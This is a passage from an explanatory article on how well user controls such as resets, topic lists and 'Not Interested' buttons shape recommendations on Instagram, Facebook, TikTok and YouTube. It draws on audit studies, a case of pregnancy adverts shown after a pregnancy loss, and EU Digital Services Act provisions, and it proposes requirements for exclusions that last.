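| Control | What it removes or changes | What it keeps | What the company promises |
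|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram reset | Recommendations in Explore, Reels and Feed | Followed accounts, unless the user chooses to unfollow them | A fresh start, which new interactions then shape |
| Instagram's Your Algorithm | Topics that the user removes or adds | The other topics on the list | An influence on future recommendations, with no stated duration |
| Facebook's written instructions | The ranking, within the same session | What Facebook has already inferred about the user | A quick response, but no duration and no exclusion |
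| TikTok refresh | The For You feed, which starts again from popular videos | The Following feed, profile, inbox, keyword filters and hidden creators | A fresh start that the user can't undo |
| TikTok's Manage Topics | How often more than ten broad topics appear | Every topic, at some level | Influence only; TikTok states that it won't eliminate any topic |
| TikTok's keyword filters | Videos containing the chosen words and, with a newer setting, similar words | Everything else | To restrict matching videos |

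MacRumors' *Instagram Tests Recommendations Reset for Fresh Start* (2024) describes the reset as removing the data behind the recommendations, while Meta's announcement refers only to clearing recommended content. Neither shows that Meta deletes its records of what a person watched.

Facebook's written instructions are the most flexible of these controls. Ana could ask for fewer videos about babies and more about school lunches, a request she probably couldn't make by choosing from a list of broad topics. However, Meta writes that it combines the text with everything it already understands about what a user enjoys. In Ana's case, that includes years of infant care. Kumari (2026) points out in *Tired of AI slop?* that users can influence the recommendations, but Facebook's ranking systems still determine what they see. Meta doesn't explain in its announcement what happens when the instruction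 conflicts with later behaviour.

### Tests on YouTube and TikTok

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube for Mozilla, is the best-known test of such controls and is now four years old. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. According to Screen Rant, it covered more than half a billion recommendations between December 2021 and June 2022. A randomised controlled part of the study tested four user controls by counting later recommendations that resembled videos the user had rejected.

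"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

So removing old evidence worked better than adding a contrary signal, though Ana would have thousands of videos to remove. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that 39.3% of participants noticed no change, while 27.6% stopped getting the unwanted videos. Another 23% had mixed results; typically the videos stopped briefly and then came back.

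Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts. They trained an account on one topic by having it watch 25 videos from a search and then every video on that topic among the next 200 in its feed. They copied its viewing history to new accounts by replaying the data the app had sent to TikTok. These clones had the same viewing history, so any later difference between them beyond chance came from how the researchers made them behave.

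In a test on cooking, two clones kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two watched each one and then pressed "Not Interested". Each pair saw 400 videos:

| Behaviour | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Watched, then pressed "Not Interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

The last share was statistically indistinguishable from that of accounts with no interest in cooking. Pressing the button evidently outweighed watching the videos, since the accounts that pressed it had watched every cooking video first, but they also pressed it every time.

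Kaplan and colleagues then tested what happens when the rejections stop. They ran five experiments for each of three topics. After 200 videos of skipping or pressing the button, some accounts started watching the topic again while others kept rejecting it. The researchers counted a relapse if the accounts that resumed watching saw significantly more of the topic than those that kept rejecting it.

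| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The explicit instruction therefore had some lasting effect, but not reliably. These counts may miss smaller relapses because, with 200 videos per account and the paper's strict significance threshold, a rise from 5% to 10% wouldn't normally count, while a rise to 13% would.

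A relapse also isn't always a fault. Accounts that watch every cooking video they see look like people who have taken up cooking again. TikTok was right to respond to their viewing if "Not Interested" means "show less", but it broke the instruction if the button means "exclude". The experiment doesn't show what happens after a single lapse like Ana's, because the accounts that relapsed watched the topic throughout the last phase.

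The results don't show that TikTok's button works better than YouTube's, either. One study used bots that consistently rejected one topic, and the other used people, who are less consistent. Kaplan and colleagues also note that their bots never took up a new interest, which might have helped push out the old one. Their classifier missed about a fifth of cooking videos when they checked it against human raters, so the real shares of cooking videos were probably higher. Results like these also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and valid only for a short time.

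### Advertising after a pregnancy loss

A control can't help someone if it lacks the option they need. In October 2025, the BBC reported on women who kept seeing pregnancy advertisements on Facebook after losing a baby. One of them, Hayley, had gone to online forums for support and then received many advertisements for maternity wear and baby products. According to Newser's *She Lost Her Pregnancy, Says Meta Is Making It Worse* (2025), a summary of the BBC's report, Facebook let people hide advertisements on topics such as chocolate and wrestling, but not pregnancy. Hayley marked some of the advertisements as spam but kept seeing others for weeks.

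Arturo Bejar, a former Meta executive, called the controls largely superficial and said the company had sometimes thrown out reports because there were too many. Meta replied that it was working to make its targeting more accurate and sensitive, and encouraged people to use the opt-out. Two accounts don't show how often this happens, but omitting the topic is a design choice, and it left Hayley with a spam button that wasn't meant for her situation.

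Someone in her position needs to be able to exclude pregnancy content from both posts and advertisements, not just ask to see less of it. A weight that cut pregnancy advertisements from ten a day to one would be a success by the usual measures, but she would still get a painful reminder every day. The service shouldn't require her to explain why she wants the exclusion. It should also err on the side of hiding too much, since wrongly hiding an advertisement for a cot does her no harm.

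### What European law requires

Trattner summarises two articles of the European Union's Digital Services Act that deal with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. Where a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose and change their preferred option directly. Article 38 requires designated very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

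Neither article creates a general right to a reset. The option under Article 38 would stop recommendations based on Ana's years of infant care, but recommendations made without her history can't reflect her new interest in gardening either. Article 27 would help her find the settings but wouldn't guarantee that an instruction lasts.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors went further, recommending complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but regulators draw on them when assessing compliance with the Act's duties to protect minors. They don't cover adults such as Ana. The Commission's Digital Fairness Act, which may address unfair personalisation, was still in preparation in November 2026.

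Trattner proposes three requirements for all users:

1. An explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
2. Users should be able to suspend one inferred interest and keep the preferences that still suit them.
3. Platforms should explain how they choose recommendations afterwards.

He would let "show less" remain adaptive as long as its meaning is clear. TikTok's Manage Topics meets that standard because the company says that topics won't disappear. Instagram's topic list comes close to the second requirement, but Instagram doesn't tell users how long removing a topic lasts. TikTok's refresh partly meets the third, since the app explains that popular videos will fill the new feed.

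The first requirement would help Ana most because it would stop the teething video from cancelling her instruction. It is difficult to enforce literally because no classifier is perfect, so a regulator would have to set a tolerance, such as no more than 1% of recommendations from an excluded topic.

An auditor could check that tolerance with scripted accounts that exclude a topic, watch one video about it from a link and then record their recommendations for a month. Suppose an account sees 20 recommendations a day and none of the 600 is about the excluded topic. If the recommendations were independent, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3/600, or 0.5%. Recommendations on the same page are related, so the auditor should use several accounts. If the topic is only paused, the auditor should also keep checking after the pause ends, to see whether a large number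 of recommendations about it suddenly appear.

### Silence, resets and requests that people ignore

Most people will never give the recommender an instruction. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people rarely adopt such controls because they are ineffective or hard to use. For example, TikTok users have to use a long press or open the share menu to find the "Not Interested" button. Instagram seems to recognise the problem. Its head, Adam Mosseri, has previewed ways to open Your Algorithm with a gesture in the feed, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026).

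Suppose the lives of 20,000 of a service's million users have recently changed, and 10% of them tell the service. It still has to infer the change for the other 18,000. It could look for patterns in the searches the 2,000 made before they told it, find other users with similar searches, and briefly ask them whether their lives have changed too. Asking is safer than automatically assuming a change, because people who speak up may differ from those who don't. The service still needs to forget old data automatically for anyone who doesn't answer.

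A full reset also discards interests that haven't changed. If 70% of Ana's page is infant care and the rest is bread baking and a comedy series she still enjoys, she loses all of it. Android Authority expects a lot of random and weaker recommendations at first. TikTok, at least, can relearn quickly. On the accounts that Kaplan and colleagues trained from scratch, 38% to 44.5% of the first 200 feed videos were on the chosen topic. But this also means that infant care can return quickly if Ana lingers on a baby video soon after the reset. Removing only that topic would be better for her.

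People may also ask for things that they then ignore. Ana might request serious documentaries in January and skip nearly all of them. If they take five of her 20 daily slots and she clicks 10% of them, compared with 50% of the videos they replaced, she loses two clicks a day. After a few weeks, the service could reasonably ask whether she still wants them. The service can revisit a request for more of something in this way because following it uses slots that she may want back. Following a request for none of something loses fewer clicks, since the service can fill the slots with other videos she likes.

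Exclusions raise a harder problem when someone cancels them on impulse, as Alice did when she told her assistant to forget her rule about unhealthy food. Under Trattner's first requirement, her deliberate change would take effect. That respects her right to change her mind, but it also lets her cancel the rule with one tap when she is tired, which is exactly when she meant it to apply. When a user creates an exclusion, the service could let her choose whether cancelling it takes effect immediately or only the next day.
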